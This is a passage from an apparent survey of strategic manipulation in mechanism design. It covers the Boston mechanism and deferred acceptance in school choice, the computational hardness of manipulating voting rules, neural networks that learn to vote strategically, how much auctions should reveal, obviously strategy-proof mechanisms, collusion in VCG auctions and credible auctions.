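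*Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) shows that this kind of repeated adjustment in school choice settles on one matching after finitely many rounds. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* trains learning algorithms instead. Deriving equilibria by hand is error-prone even for specialists. Khezr and Menezes, in *A new characterization of equilibrium in multiple-object uniform-price auctions*, found mistakes in two earlier analyses of the two-unit auction, including the one by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn. In the corrected equilibrium, a threshold value separates bidders who bid 0 for a second unit from those who bid a positive amount below its value.

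### Honest participants among exact ones

In the first-price illustration, the honest bidder gained nothing, but its exact rival would have done better against another exact bidder. The rival gained 1/12 on average against an honest opponent and 1/6 against an exact one, because an exact opponent also bids less. The seller paid for both gains. School choice has no seller to bear the loss, so one child's gain from strategy often comes at another child's expense.

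In 2008, Pathak and Sönmez studied this for the Boston mechanism by dividing families into sincere ones, who always rank schools honestly, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best response to everyone else. One of their examples fits Maya, who prefers A to B and B to C and has top priority at B. Leo and Nina both like B best, but Leo's second choice is C and Nina's is A. Leo has priority over Nina at B, and Nina has priority over Maya at A.

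| | Maya | Leo | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, everyone honest | A | B | C |
| Boston, Leo and Nina exact | C | B | A |
| Deferred acceptance | B | C | A |

Nina can see that she will lose B to Leo, so she ranks A first and takes it from Maya. Leo already has B, so Maya's honest ranking gets her C, the school she likes least. Under DA, the same ranking would have got her B.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that this happens in general. The equilibria of the Boston mechanism produce exactly the stable matchings of a market with altered priorities. At every school except her first choice, a sincere child drops behind all the sophisticated children and any sincere children who ranked the school higher than she did. Sophisticated children do at least as well in their best equilibrium as they would under DA. If one sincere child becomes sophisticated, she does no worse in the best equilibrium and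 the other sophisticated children do no better, so sophisticated families have an interest in other families staying sincere.

This may explain a dispute in Boston. A group of about 180 well-informed parents met regularly to discuss how to rank schools, and its leader spoke against replacing the mechanism. In *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Sönmez recalls that in nearly two years no other group had expressed interest in keeping it. If every family had been sophisticated, they should all have welcomed DA, because it produces the stable matching that is best for every child. The city's school committee voted for the change in July 2005, after its superintendent argued that a strategy-proof mechanism "levels the playing field".

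Between 2000 and 2004, nearly 20 per cent of students put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and 27 per cent of those students got no place at any school they had listed. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues showed that many unassigned students could have got into a school on their list by ranking the schools differently.

Sincere families don't always lose. Even in Pathak and Sönmez's model, a sincere child can gain at the expense of another sincere child by ranking a school higher. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) argues that when priorities are coarse, so that many children have equal priority at a school, some sincere students prefer the Boston mechanism to DA. The claim that sincere families lose is therefore strongest where priorities are strict and the sophisticated families know a lot about everyone else.

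A NOM mechanism can expose honest participants to the same harm. When Ines ranks schools honestly under EADA, Tess gets C, her first choice. When Ines lies and gets A, Omar takes C, and Tess, who was honest, gets B. One exact applicant with a good estimate of what Omar wants would be enough to make Tess lose her place at C.

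## Does it help if a profitable lie is hard to compute?

In the auction and matching examples so far, a bidder could find its best lie with a formula or a few million quick simulations. A designer might hope to choose a mechanism for which the search takes impractically long. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed this for voting, where strategy-proofness is rarely an option. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, a rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings is manipulable if at least three candidates can win and no single voter dictates the result.

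### What a hardness result promises

Under many familiar voting rules, a voter who has seen the other ballots can find a profitable lie quickly. For example, the Borda rule with four candidates gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, and the other ballots give A 5 points, B 7, C 4 and D 2. An honest ballot raises A to 8 and B to 9, so B wins.

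To elect A, the voter puts A first and fills each lower place with any remaining candidate that would not catch up with A there. B can't go second because it would reach 9, so C goes second and reaches 6. D goes third and reaches 3. B goes last and stays at 7, so A wins with 8. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a winning ballot whenever one exists, provided that a candidate's score depends only on which candidates the voter ranks below it and never falls when the voter ranks more candidates below it. Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head victories, also meets this condition.

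The procedure fails for *second-order Copeland*, which resembles the tie-breaks in some chess tournaments. If candidates tie on victories, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Ranking one candidate above another can therefore help a third candidate who beat the first.

Bartholdi and colleagues construct elections in which the voter's ballot settles tied head-to-head contests. Each main rival of the voter's favourite has beaten three of the candidates who are tied, and catches up with the favourite only if all three win their ties. The voter must therefore make at least one of each rival's three lose. With 20 ties there are about a million ways to settle them, and with 60 more than a billion billion.

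This puzzle is another form of a standard logic problem that is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for solving it in every case would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Fast methods for NP-hard problems exist only if P equals NP. So unless P equals NP, no method of manipulating second-order Copeland is fast in every case, though the result doesn't establish how many cases are slow.

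### Slow calculations and hidden lies

Computational hardness and NOM protect against lies in different ways. Bartholdi and colleagues assume that the voter knows every other ballot, and they count only the time it takes to process that information. NOM doesn't depend on time, but on whether a lie improves the best or worst case, since those are the only improvements a limited bidder can recognise.

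Copeland's rule elects any candidate who beats all the others head to head, so by Aziz and Lam's result it has no obvious manipulation in the NOM sense. Yet the simple procedure above quickly finds the profitable lies that remain.

A bidder that reasons well enough can find a profitable lie that is merely non-obvious, but no computer could finish a long enough calculation. Computational hardness could therefore protect a mechanism against much stronger bidders than NOM can, if the hard cases came up in practice.

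### Most cases are easy

Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated the main objections. They compared their aim to that of cryptography, where a code should be dependably hard to break, but conceded that they had proved only worst-case hardness. They also noted that a voter can try every possible ballot when there are few candidates. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, use this exhaustive search to set the answer key for a test of language models.

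Even with many candidates, a voter can often avoid trying every ballot. *Instant runoff voting*, which much of this literature calls single transferable vote (STV), repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Manipulating it is NP-hard, but Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, cites an algorithm that takes at most about 1.62^m search steps for m candidates, far fewer than the number of possible rankings.

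| Candidates | Possible rankings | Search steps in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 11 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 124 |
| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | 15,500 |
| 100 | about 10^158 | about 10^21 |

With 100 candidates the worst case is still too hard to compute, but it seems to be rare. Walsh tested many millions of elections, with random votes, correlated votes and real voting records. It was almost always easy either to find a manipulation or to prove that none existed. For instant runoff, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) reports that no election took more than a few minutes to solve, and conjectures that the calculation may be easy for a single manipulator whenever there are at most a hundred voters and candidates.

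Finding a profitable lie can be hard even with only three candidates. Under the *veto rule*, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose a coalition whose members' votes have different weights wants to elect one of three candidates. The members must divide their vetoes between the other two so that both lose, and finding such a division is NP-hard. Walsh found that this problem was nearly always easy to solve too.

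### Random lies

A designer might invent a rule that makes profitable lies harder to compute in typical cases. Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limit what such a rule could achieve. They assume that every voter is equally likely to have any ranking. They apply to any rule that is not too close to a dictatorship or to a choice between only two candidates.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues proved in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) that, with three candidates, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. A voter with three candidates has only six ballots to try, so this result has no bearing on computation. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike, and Mossel and Rácz (2011), in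 *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction.

The lie in these later results is a simple one in which the voter randomly shuffles four candidates who are next to each other in the voter's true ranking. The chance that this helps falls at most polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow, so trial and error across random elections finds a successful lie after a polynomial number of attempts. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

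However, the proven minimum odds are tiny. Let ε be the smallest share of elections whose results would have to change to make the voting rule strategy-proof. Mossel and Rácz prove that with n voters and k candidates, some voter can manipulate at least ε^15 / (10^39 n^67 k^166) of elections. With 100 voters and 10 candidates, this lower bound is at most one election in 10^339. They believe the true share is higher and did not try to improve the bound. The theorem rules out a reasonable voting rule under which profitable lies become exponentially rare, but Walsh's experiments are better evidence that real manipulators could find them.

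### Manipulating deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance has no such computational barrier for a single participant. When schools propose, a child can sometimes gain by turning one down. That school then proposes to another child, who may give up a place at a school the first child prefers. The preferred school may then propose to the first child.

The child needs to consider relatively few rankings. In *Two for One & One for All*, Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2022) prove that, if each school has one place, the child can get any result a false ranking can produce by moving two schools to the top of the true ranking and leaving the rest in order. With 1,000 schools, this means running the procedure on 999,000 lists, which is manageable. According to *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2015), Teo and colleagues had already published an efficient algorithm in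 2001, prompted by Singapore's process for assigning primary-school students. Vaish and Garg later showed that the best lie needs to move only one school up the list, so it may also be hard for an administrator to spot.

Colleges with several places can manipulate deferred acceptance as well. In *On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, Aziz, Seedig and von Wedel (2015) give a polynomial-time method for finding a profitable lie when students propose. When colleges propose, a college with q places needs at most 2^(q−1) − 1 runs of the procedure, however large the market. This limit is 511 runs for ten places and more than 500 million for thirty.

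Aziz and colleagues also simulated markets with 100 to 200 students and 15 to 30 colleges. On average, at least one college could gain by lying in 37 per cent of markets when students proposed and in 70 per cent when colleges did. These algorithms all assume that the manipulator knows everyone else's preferences.

Walsh and three co-authors designed a different stable matching procedure that is NP-hard to manipulate. It uses instant runoff voting to decide whose preferences count most, and the NP-hardness comes from that vote. Walsh's own experiments with instant runoff therefore give reason to doubt that the procedure would be hard to manipulate in practice.

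### Networks that learned to manipulate votes

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested whether neural networks could learn to manipulate votes without seeing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes, small by today's standards. Each network acted as one voter under one of eight voting rules, in elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters.

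A neural network received the voter's value for each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. It gave a probability to each ranking the voter could submit, and during training it learned to favour the rankings that were best against the actual ballots. Its gains were compared with those of an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot.

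- **Borda** was highly manipulable. Even fairly small networks learned to profit when they knew only the head-to-head winners.
- **Instant runoff** resisted most kinds of limited information, although the ideal manipulator gained more from it than from some other rules. Networks that knew only who would win an honest vote still achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal gain.
- **Minimax and Split Cycle**, two rules based on head-to-head margins, were the least manipulable overall. With the same information about the honest winner, networks gained almost nothing or did worse than honest voters.

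Networks also learned to profit under Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate, in two of the three models that generated voters' preferences. In the third, where voters prefer candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks failed to profit under Nanson, Minimax and Split Cycle.

Computational hardness cannot explain this resistance. Six candidates can be ranked in only 720 ways, so an agent with all the ballots could try every one. The networks did not have the ballots. A stronger agent with the same information as the networks might do better by simulating many elections consistent with that information.

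Researchers in 2026 have paid more attention to how much a voter can gain by lying. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of their honest ballot a voter would need to guarantee doing at least as well as they would with their best lie. In the worst case, the voter needs m − 2 extra copies under Borda with m candidates, and n − 1 under instant runoff with n voters. With four candidates and 101 voters, a lie can be worth 2 honest votes under Borda and 100 under instant runoff.

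Berker and colleagues prove that if a rule treats all voters alike and gives every candidate some way to win, it cannot guarantee a figure below m − 2 for electorates of every size. They point out that a larger advantage gives voters more reason to do a difficult calculation. Instant runoff is hard to manipulate in the worst case, but a successful manipulator can gain a lot. Under Borda, by contrast, profitable lies are easy to find even with poor information.

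Researchers have also begun to train voting rules to withstand manipulation. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) trained one neural network to choose winners while another cast strategic ballots for about a fifth of the voters. The resulting rules withstood strategic voting better than rules trained on honest votes, even when strategic voters knew everyone's true preferences, but remained partly exploitable when those voters knew who would win an honest vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also treats manipulation as an attack whose success rate a designer can measure and reduce, and notes that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to learned rules.

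### Very large auctions

Hardness is more likely to matter in a *combinatorial auction*, where bidders can bid on packages of items. Thirty licences can form more than a billion packages. Choosing the compatible bids with the highest total is NP-hard, and a bidder has to solve that problem each time it tests a lie against a possible set of rival bids. If solving it once takes ten minutes, solving it 10,000 times takes about ten weeks on one machine. A bidder with a thousand machines could finish in under two hours, so the protection that hardness provides depends partly on the bidder's budget.

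A bidder also doesn't need to find the best lie to profit. In a pay-as-bid auction, it can lower all its bids by a tenth and gain whenever it still wins the same package. The hardness results for voting are stronger in this respect, because they apply to finding any lie that helps.

Honest bidders and the auctioneer face the same difficulty. The bidders may have to value a huge number of packages, and the auctioneer has to choose the winners. If the auctioneer takes a shortcut, the auction may no longer be strategy-proof. Suppose one bidder values licences A and B together at 10, a second values A at 8 and a third values B at 7. The best allocation gives A to the second bidder and B to the third, for a total of 15. A shortcut that accepts the highest single bid first gives both licences to the first bidder.

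If the auctioneer then applies the Vickrey payment rule, the first bidder pays 8 + 7 = 15 for the bids it displaced. It loses 5 by bidding honestly, so it would have done better to bid nothing. The auction would be strategy-proof if the auctioneer could compute the best allocation, but with the shortcut, a bidder that can predict the mistakes has a reason to lie.

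## Does not knowing the other reports protect the mechanism?

The definition of NOM compares best and worst cases but does not specify why a participant would look only at those. Troyan and Morrill had in mind a limited bidder who cannot reason contingently. Reveler (2019), in *Low Information Manipulations of Stable School Choice Mechanisms*, instead takes NOM to describe participants who know nothing about one another's preferences.

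The same mechanisms are NOM under either reading, but the choice of reading matters a lot for an exact bidder. Computing power alone removes the protection if participants overlook hidden lies because they can't compare actions case by case. It has much less effect if they overlook them because they don't know which case they are in, since even an exact bidder needs data to judge which cases are likely.

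Ignorance of the other reports doesn't always keep a bidder honest. In a first-price auction, a bidder with no beliefs about its rival can still limit its largest possible loss by bidding half its value. In matching, though, lying is often risky, so missing information does more to discourage it.

### A lie that depends on one other student

Suppose two students, s1 and s2, apply to two schools with one place each.

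| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student s1 | A | B |
| Student s2 | B | A |
| School A | s2 | s1 |
| School B | s1 | s2 |

In school-proposing DA, school A makes an offer to s2 and school B makes one to s1. If both students are honest, each keeps their only offer, so s1 gets B and s2 gets A.

Now suppose s1 lists only A:

1. School A proposes to s2, and school B proposes to s1, who rejects it.
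2. School B proposes to s2, who prefers it and gives up A.
3. School A proposes to s1, who accepts.

The lie works only because s2 ranks B first. If s2 ranked A first, s2 would reject school B at step 2, and s1 would get no place. As long as s2 lists both schools, s1 gets a place at B by reporting honestly, whichever school s2 ranks first.

Say that A is worth 1 to s1, B is worth x, and having no place is worth 0. If p is the probability that s2 ranks B first, honesty brings x and the lie brings p on average. The lie therefore pays exactly when p > x. It is not an obvious manipulation, because its worst case is worse than B and its best case is no better than the truth's. (An honest s1 would get A if s2 listed only B.)

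Fernandez (2018), in *Essays on Market Design*, uses the same market with doctors and hospitals. Economists call a shortened preference list a *truncation*. Coles and Shorrer (2013) study how far participants should truncate when they know only how likely various preferences are. They build on a proof by Roth and Rothblum that, in certain symmetric settings, some truncation is the best report.

To decide whether to lie, s1 has to estimate p. The rankings of a hundred earlier students like s2 would give an estimate with a typical error of at most 0.05. But past results would not help if everyone had been honest, because s1 would then get B and s2 would get A whichever school s2 ranked first. The only way to learn about p from results is to lie and see what happens.

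A student who applies once can't run that experiment, but an AI agent that acts for many students can. Suppose copies of one agent represent 1,000 students, each in a separate pair like this one, and x is 0.6. The copies lie for 100 students and pool the results. If none of the lies works, those students lose 60 in total. If 75 work, lying for the other 900 students should gain about 0.15 each, or 135 in total.

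### A little public information

Reveler considers a student with partial knowledge of the other reports, who knows only how many students rank each school first. Even this can make a hidden lie obvious under every stable mechanism except student-proposing DA that meets a mild condition. The result must stay the same if every student moves the best school they could get in any stable matching to the top of their list.

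The proof uses a case in which no school is the first choice of more students than it has places, so giving every student their first choice is a stable matching. If one student lies by listing only her favourite school, that matching is still stable, so she has a place in at least one stable matching. By the rural hospital theorem, the same students have places in every stable matching. Any stable mechanism must therefore give her a place at her favourite school, the only one on her list, whereas an honest list might get her a worse result.

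This proof doesn't cover oversubscribed schools, which real school systems usually have. It shows that public totals can be enough to expose a lie, but not how often they are enough.

### No regrets afterwards

Fernandez defends DA with a guarantee that relies on participants seeing the final matching but not each other's rankings. A participant *regrets* a report if, given what they see, some other report would certainly have done at least as well and might have done better. A mechanism is *regret-free truth-telling* if nobody ever regrets an honest report.

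*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) gives a compact version for voting. Let f(P, R) be the winner when a voter with true ranking P votes honestly and the others submit ballots R. Whenever a lie P′ would have done better against R, there must be some other set of ballots R* that meets two conditions:

- f(P, R*) = f(P, R), so the honest voter sees the same winner.
- The voter prefers f(P, R*) to f(P′, R*), so the lie would have done worse.

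In the two-student example, an honest s1 who gets B doesn't know whether listing only A would have led to A or to nothing, so s1 doesn't regret being honest. If s1 lies by listing only A and gets nothing, s1 knows that honesty would have led to B and regrets the lie. Fernandez proves that under DA, no participant on either side ever regrets being honest. Any other report can lead to regret, unless it only reorders options the participant would refuse anyway.

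Some stable mechanisms lack this property. The *median stable mechanism* orders the stable matchings from best to worst for one side and picks the middle one. Suppose there are five, and an honest student gets her third-best result. If she had cut every school worse than the one she got from her list, only the three best matchings would have remained stable, and the median would have been her second-best result. Whatever the others' rankings were, the cut would have removed only results worse than hers, so she knows it could not have hurt her and might have helped. She therefore regrets being honest.

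Fernandez cites evidence that fear of regret affects how people behave. An exact bidder that cares only about its average result has no such fear. If p is 0.75 and x is 0.6, it lies, even though it will then get no place a quarter of the time.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the rankings private. If the organisers publish them, s1 learns which case occurred and regrets reporting honestly whenever the lie would have helped. The guarantee also fails if s1 and s2 are copies of one agent that share their preferences before the match, because s1 then knows that the lie will succeed. The lie also moves s2 from A to B, which s2 prefers.

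### Large markets

SP-L offers a different kind of protection, because it assumes from the start that the participant knows how likely the others' reports are. Azevedo and Budish define it for a mechanism that can operate at any size. Suppose a participant reports t and the other n − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution m. Let φⁿ(t, m) be the resulting lottery over results, and let u_t be the average value of a lottery to a participant of type t. The mechanism is SP-L if, for every m in which each type has a positive probability and every ε > 0, there is a market size n₀ such that for all n ≥ n₀ and all types t and t′,

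u_t[φⁿ(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φⁿ(t′, m)] − ε.

In words, once the market is large enough, no participant can gain more than ε on average by lying. This guarantee still holds if past data reveals m, because the definition already allows for a participant who knows m.

The uniform-price auction is SP-L because one bidder has little effect on the price in a large market. Our earlier bidder, who valued a first unit at 10 and a second at 9, did best in a two-unit auction by bidding 0 for the second. Suppose the seller instead offers K units, and at least K − 1 honest rivals want one unit each, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. Raising the second bid slightly can win a second unit, but if the bid still loses, it can raise the price of the first. The best second bid balances these effects and equals 9 − 1/(K − 2) when K is at least 3.

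| Units for sale | Best bid for a second unit worth 9 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 8.90 |
| 102 | 8.99 |

With three units and two rivals, a bidder's best lie earns only 0.007 more than honesty on average, compared with 0.9 more with two units and one rival.

In a pay-as-bid auction, a winning bidder pays its own bid, however many others take part. Suppose the lowest winning bid in a large auction is usually close to 6. A bidder who values a unit at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, but usually gains nearly 4 by bidding slightly above 6. As the number of bidders grows, the lowest winning bid becomes easier to predict, so underbidding becomes less risky.

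Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism is SP-L if no participant would rather have someone else's result, apart from differences due to a lottery. This holds because a participant who imitates another type in a large market gets roughly what that type gets. A uniform-price auction meets the condition because everyone faces the same price and gets the number of units they want at that price. A pay-as-bid auction doesn't, because an honest high bidder would rather have paid what a lower winning bidder paid.

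Stable matching also passes when lotteries break ties and participants belong to a fixed set of groups whose members the other side treats as equals. The Boston mechanism does not. In one of Azevedo and Budish's examples, two schools each have places for a sixth of the students. Two-thirds of students prefer A, one-third prefer B, and a lottery breaks ties. Both schools fill up in the first round, so a student who ranks A first gets in with probability 1/4, and one who ranks B first gets in with probability 1/2. A student who prefers A does better by ranking B first if B is worth more than half as much to them as A. To work this out, they need to know only how popular the schools are.

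Even for SP-L mechanisms, the guarantee covers only one participant who changes one report. A firm that runs a thousand copies of an agent in one auction can lower all their bids together and move the price as a single large bidder would. The guarantee also limits only the average gain from lying. A mechanism can be SP-L even if a lie gains 5 in half of all cases and loses 5 in the other half, but a bidder that sees the actual reports can lie only in the cases where it gains.

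Small gains from manipulation add up over repeated auctions, but the threat is easy to exaggerate. A bidder that gains 0.007 in each of a million three-unit auctions earns about 7,000 in total, on top of the more than 12 million it would earn by bidding honestly.

### Learning from earlier rounds

How quickly a bidder can estimate the distribution of rival bids depends partly on what the auctioneer publishes. In *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2023) study a bidder that enters repeated first-price auctions and learns what an item is worth only if it wins. They calculate, up to logarithmic factors, how much the bidder must lose while learning to bid well. This loss depends on how much the auctioneer discloses about competing bids after each round, and on whether the bids and values follow a stable pattern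 or an adversary chooses them.

For example, suppose our bidder bids 5 and loses. If the auctioneer publishes the winning bid of 8, the bidder learns what it had to beat. If the auctioneer tells the bidder only that it lost, the bidder learns that the winning bid was at least 5. But copies of the bidder can bid different amounts in many similar auctions and compare results to recover much of what the auctioneer withholds.

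Repeated rounds can even eliminate a dominant strategy if bidders can observe too much about one another. *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (2025) studies buyers who wait in a queue for items that arrive over time. In one example, two buyers who value an item at 3 and 6 are present when the first item arrives. Two more buyers, who each value an item at 5, arrive before the second item. These newcomers stay away if they see that the buyer who values an item at 6 is still waiting, and otherwise bid honestly.

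If the buyer with a value of 3 bids honestly, they lose both auctions. If they instead bid 7, they win the first item, and the buyer with a value of 6 stays in the queue and deters the newcomers. The mechanism charges the lowest bid that would still have won one of the two items, given how the others behaved. That bid is 2, so the buyer gains 1 by lying.

The newcomers have no clear reason to behave this way, but a dominant strategy must be best whatever the others do. The mechanism avoids the problem by hiding buyers' identities and past bids, so newcomers can't react to them.

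### How much should an auction reveal?

A designer who relies on keeping reports hidden must also decide whom to hide them from. In a sealed first-price auction, the auctioneer sees every bid. In a *descending auction*, where the price falls until someone accepts it, the auctioneer sees no losing bids, but every loser learns the exact winning bid. *Private From Whom?* (2025) finds no such trade-off between second-price and ascending auctions, because the ascending auction reveals strictly less to the auctioneer and the same amount to the bidders.

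Sellers may be tempted to share what they know. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) analyses a first-price auction in which the seller can tell other bidders the highest bid so far. This option lowers the seller's revenue compared with an auction in which the seller reveals nothing. Secrecy can also protect bidders from the seller. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) finds that hiding the number of bidders helps deter *shill bidding*, in which a seller submits fake bids to raise the price.

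Transparency also has benefits, at least for people. *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Nagel and Saitto, 2025) cites several experiments in which participants played better when they could see more of what others had done, even though honesty was no longer dominant. Seeing more leaves participants with fewer cases to consider.

They also prove that in a sealed second-price auction, honesty stops being dominant if any information about one bid reaches another bidder before it bids. Suppose our bidder values the item at 10, and a rival will learn whether it bid exactly 10. The rival could plan to bid 9 if so and 0 otherwise. Honesty then gains 1, while a bid of 11 gains 10. In a mechanism that asks each participant for one report, honesty can stay dominant after such a disclosure only if it is obviously dominant in Li's sense. This explains why an ascending auction can safely tell every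 bidder which others have dropped out.

For auctions that can't use a clock, Nagel and Saitto propose a weaker standard. A mechanism is *as-if dominant* if it meets two conditions:

- Each participant has a strategy that would be dominant if the others ignored what they saw during the mechanism.
- When everyone plays such a strategy, nobody can gain by changing theirs, even after learning everyone's type.

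An online second-price auction in which people bid whenever they like meets the standard exactly when nobody can see whether someone else has bid an amount β or more until the final price is certain to be at least β. The most transparent format that meets it shows all losing bids but hides the current highest bid, as eBay does.

To see why the highest bid must stay hidden, suppose our bidder has bid 10 and a rival values the item at 8. If the rival can see the 10, it knows it can't win at a profit, so any losing bid is equally good for it. It might bid 2 or 9 depending on the bid it sees, which could give our bidder a reason to bid something other than 10. If the rival can't see the 10, then as far as it knows it might still win, so it has the usual reason to bid 8.

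An exact bidder doesn't need the help that people get from transparency, and it can use the information better than they can. Nagel and Saitto recommend their standard for participants who meet only occasionally, and warn that too much transparency may help sophisticated bidders collude when they meet repeatedly.

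## What is obvious strategy-proofness still worth when bidders need no help?

Every OSP mechanism is also strategy-proof, so a bidder acting alone can't gain by lying, however well it computes and however much it knows about its rivals. But a bidder that reasons perfectly is just as honest in a second-price auction, where a limited bidder might make a mistake. A designer who chose the ascending auction only to spare bidders contingent reasoning therefore has no reason to prefer it when every bidder reasons perfectly.

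OSP also restricts what bidders can gain by lying together and protects bidders who can't see what the auctioneer is doing. Neither benefit depends on bidders reasoning poorly.

### Lying together

Strategy-proofness only rules out gains from lying by a single bidder acting alone. Li proves that in an OSP mechanism, no group can deviate together and leave every member strictly better off. To see why, suppose a group has a plan that would do this for some behaviour by everyone else and some outcome of any lotteries.

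1. Some member must be the first to depart from the honest strategy. Until then, the game has gone exactly as it would have if the whole group had been honest.
2. At that point, honesty can still lead to the honest result, while departing can lead to the plan's result, which this member prefers.
3. The best result of departing therefore beats the worst result of honesty, so the mechanism is not OSP.

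How well the members know or trust one another makes no difference, because OSP requires that lying not benefit a member even if everyone else behaves in the way most helpful to the liar.

Strategy-proofness alone doesn't give this protection. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) auction extends the Vickrey auction to packages of different items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the value that the others lose because of its presence. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe a sale of two spectrum licences in which two losing bidders can still cheat together. A large bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for just one. Two small bidders each want one licence and value it at $0.5 billion.

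| $ billion | Everyone honest | Small bidders each bid 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large bidder's bid for the pair | 2 | 2 |
| Small bidders' bids for one licence | 0.5 each | 2 each |
| Winner | Large bidder | Small bidders |
| Seller's revenue | 1 | 0 |
| Each small bidder's gain | 0 | 0.5 |

The small bidders pay nothing because, judging by the bids, neither reduces the total value the others receive. If one of them stayed away, the best total for the remaining bidders would be 2, from either the large bidder or the other small one. With both present, the other small bidder still gets a licence it claims to value at 2.

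The plan works only if both small bidders lie, so each must trust the other to do so. If just one bids 2, it wins a licence but pays 1.5 for it, a net loss of 1, while its honest partner wins the other licence for free.

A single bidder with two names doesn't have this problem. Ausubel and Milgrom replace the small bidders with one company that values each licence at 0.5 and the pair at 1. If it bids honestly, it loses. If it registers twice and bids 2 under each name, it wins both licences and pays nothing. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this because it takes the list of participants as given.

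The trick depends on the large bidder wanting only the pair. If it would pay 1 for either licence alone, each small bidder that bid 2 would have to pay 1 for a licence it values at 0.5. Ausubel and Milgrom show that the VCG auction is safe from these tricks if every bidder treats the items as *substitutes*, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces the bidder's demand for another. If even one bidder doesn't, the tricks become possible for some values that the other bidders could have.

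Some mechanisms that are not OSP also stop groups from gaining together. The second-price auction for one item is not OSP, but only one bidder can win, so no group of two or more can all gain. Top trading cycles (TTC), the mechanism for exchanging houses, is even more resistant because, as Doi and colleagues note, no group of owners can make one member better off without making another worse off, although TTC has no OSP version in general.

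### Promises that one bidder can check

An exact bidder understands the rules of a second-price auction, but it can't tell whether the auctioneer is following them. If it bids 10 and is told it owes 9, the highest rival bid might have been 9 or 4.

Li's second theorem concerns this kind of uncertainty. In it, an organiser communicates with each participant privately and can make only *bilateral commitments*, which are promises about the messages and choices that participant will receive and the result that may follow. The organiser can do anything that no participant could recognise as a broken promise. Li proves that if each participant's strategy must be best whatever the others do, and whatever the organiser does within its promises, the organiser can achieve exactly the results that have an OSP mechanism.

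This follows from his theorem about lookalike games. An organiser who makes such a promise to a bidder is in effect promising to run some game that the bidder can't distinguish from the advertised one. A limited bidder can't tell the games apart because it reasons poorly, and even an exact bidder can't because it doesn't see the other bids. Either way, the bidder can rely on a strategy only if it is dominant in every lookalike game, which is equivalent to being obviously dominant.

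In a second-price auction, a bidder who suspects that the auctioneer will charge its full bid has a reason to bid less than its value. In an ascending auction, a dishonest auctioneer can push up the price by inventing rivals, but the bidder's best strategy is still to stay in until the price passes its value.

Better evidence makes this benefit of OSP less valuable, even though better reasoning doesn't. For example, if all bidders in a second-price auction announced their bids publicly at the same moment, anyone could check the price, and an exact bidder would have no reason to prefer the ascending format.

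### Would the auctioneer cheat?

An invented rival can cost our bidder money without changing the best strategy. Akbarpour and Li (2020) therefore study the auctioneer's incentives in *Credible Auctions*. They call a departure from the rules *safe* if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is *credible* if no safe departure would earn the auctioneer more on average than following the rules.

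The second-price auction is not credible. If someone bids $100, the auctioneer can invent a rival bid of $99 and charge $99. One Connecticut auctioneer admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when it was well above the second-highest bid.

Akbarpour and Li study auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. They find that an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. Each format in the table uses the *reserve price*, or minimum price, that earns the seller the most.

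| Auction | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

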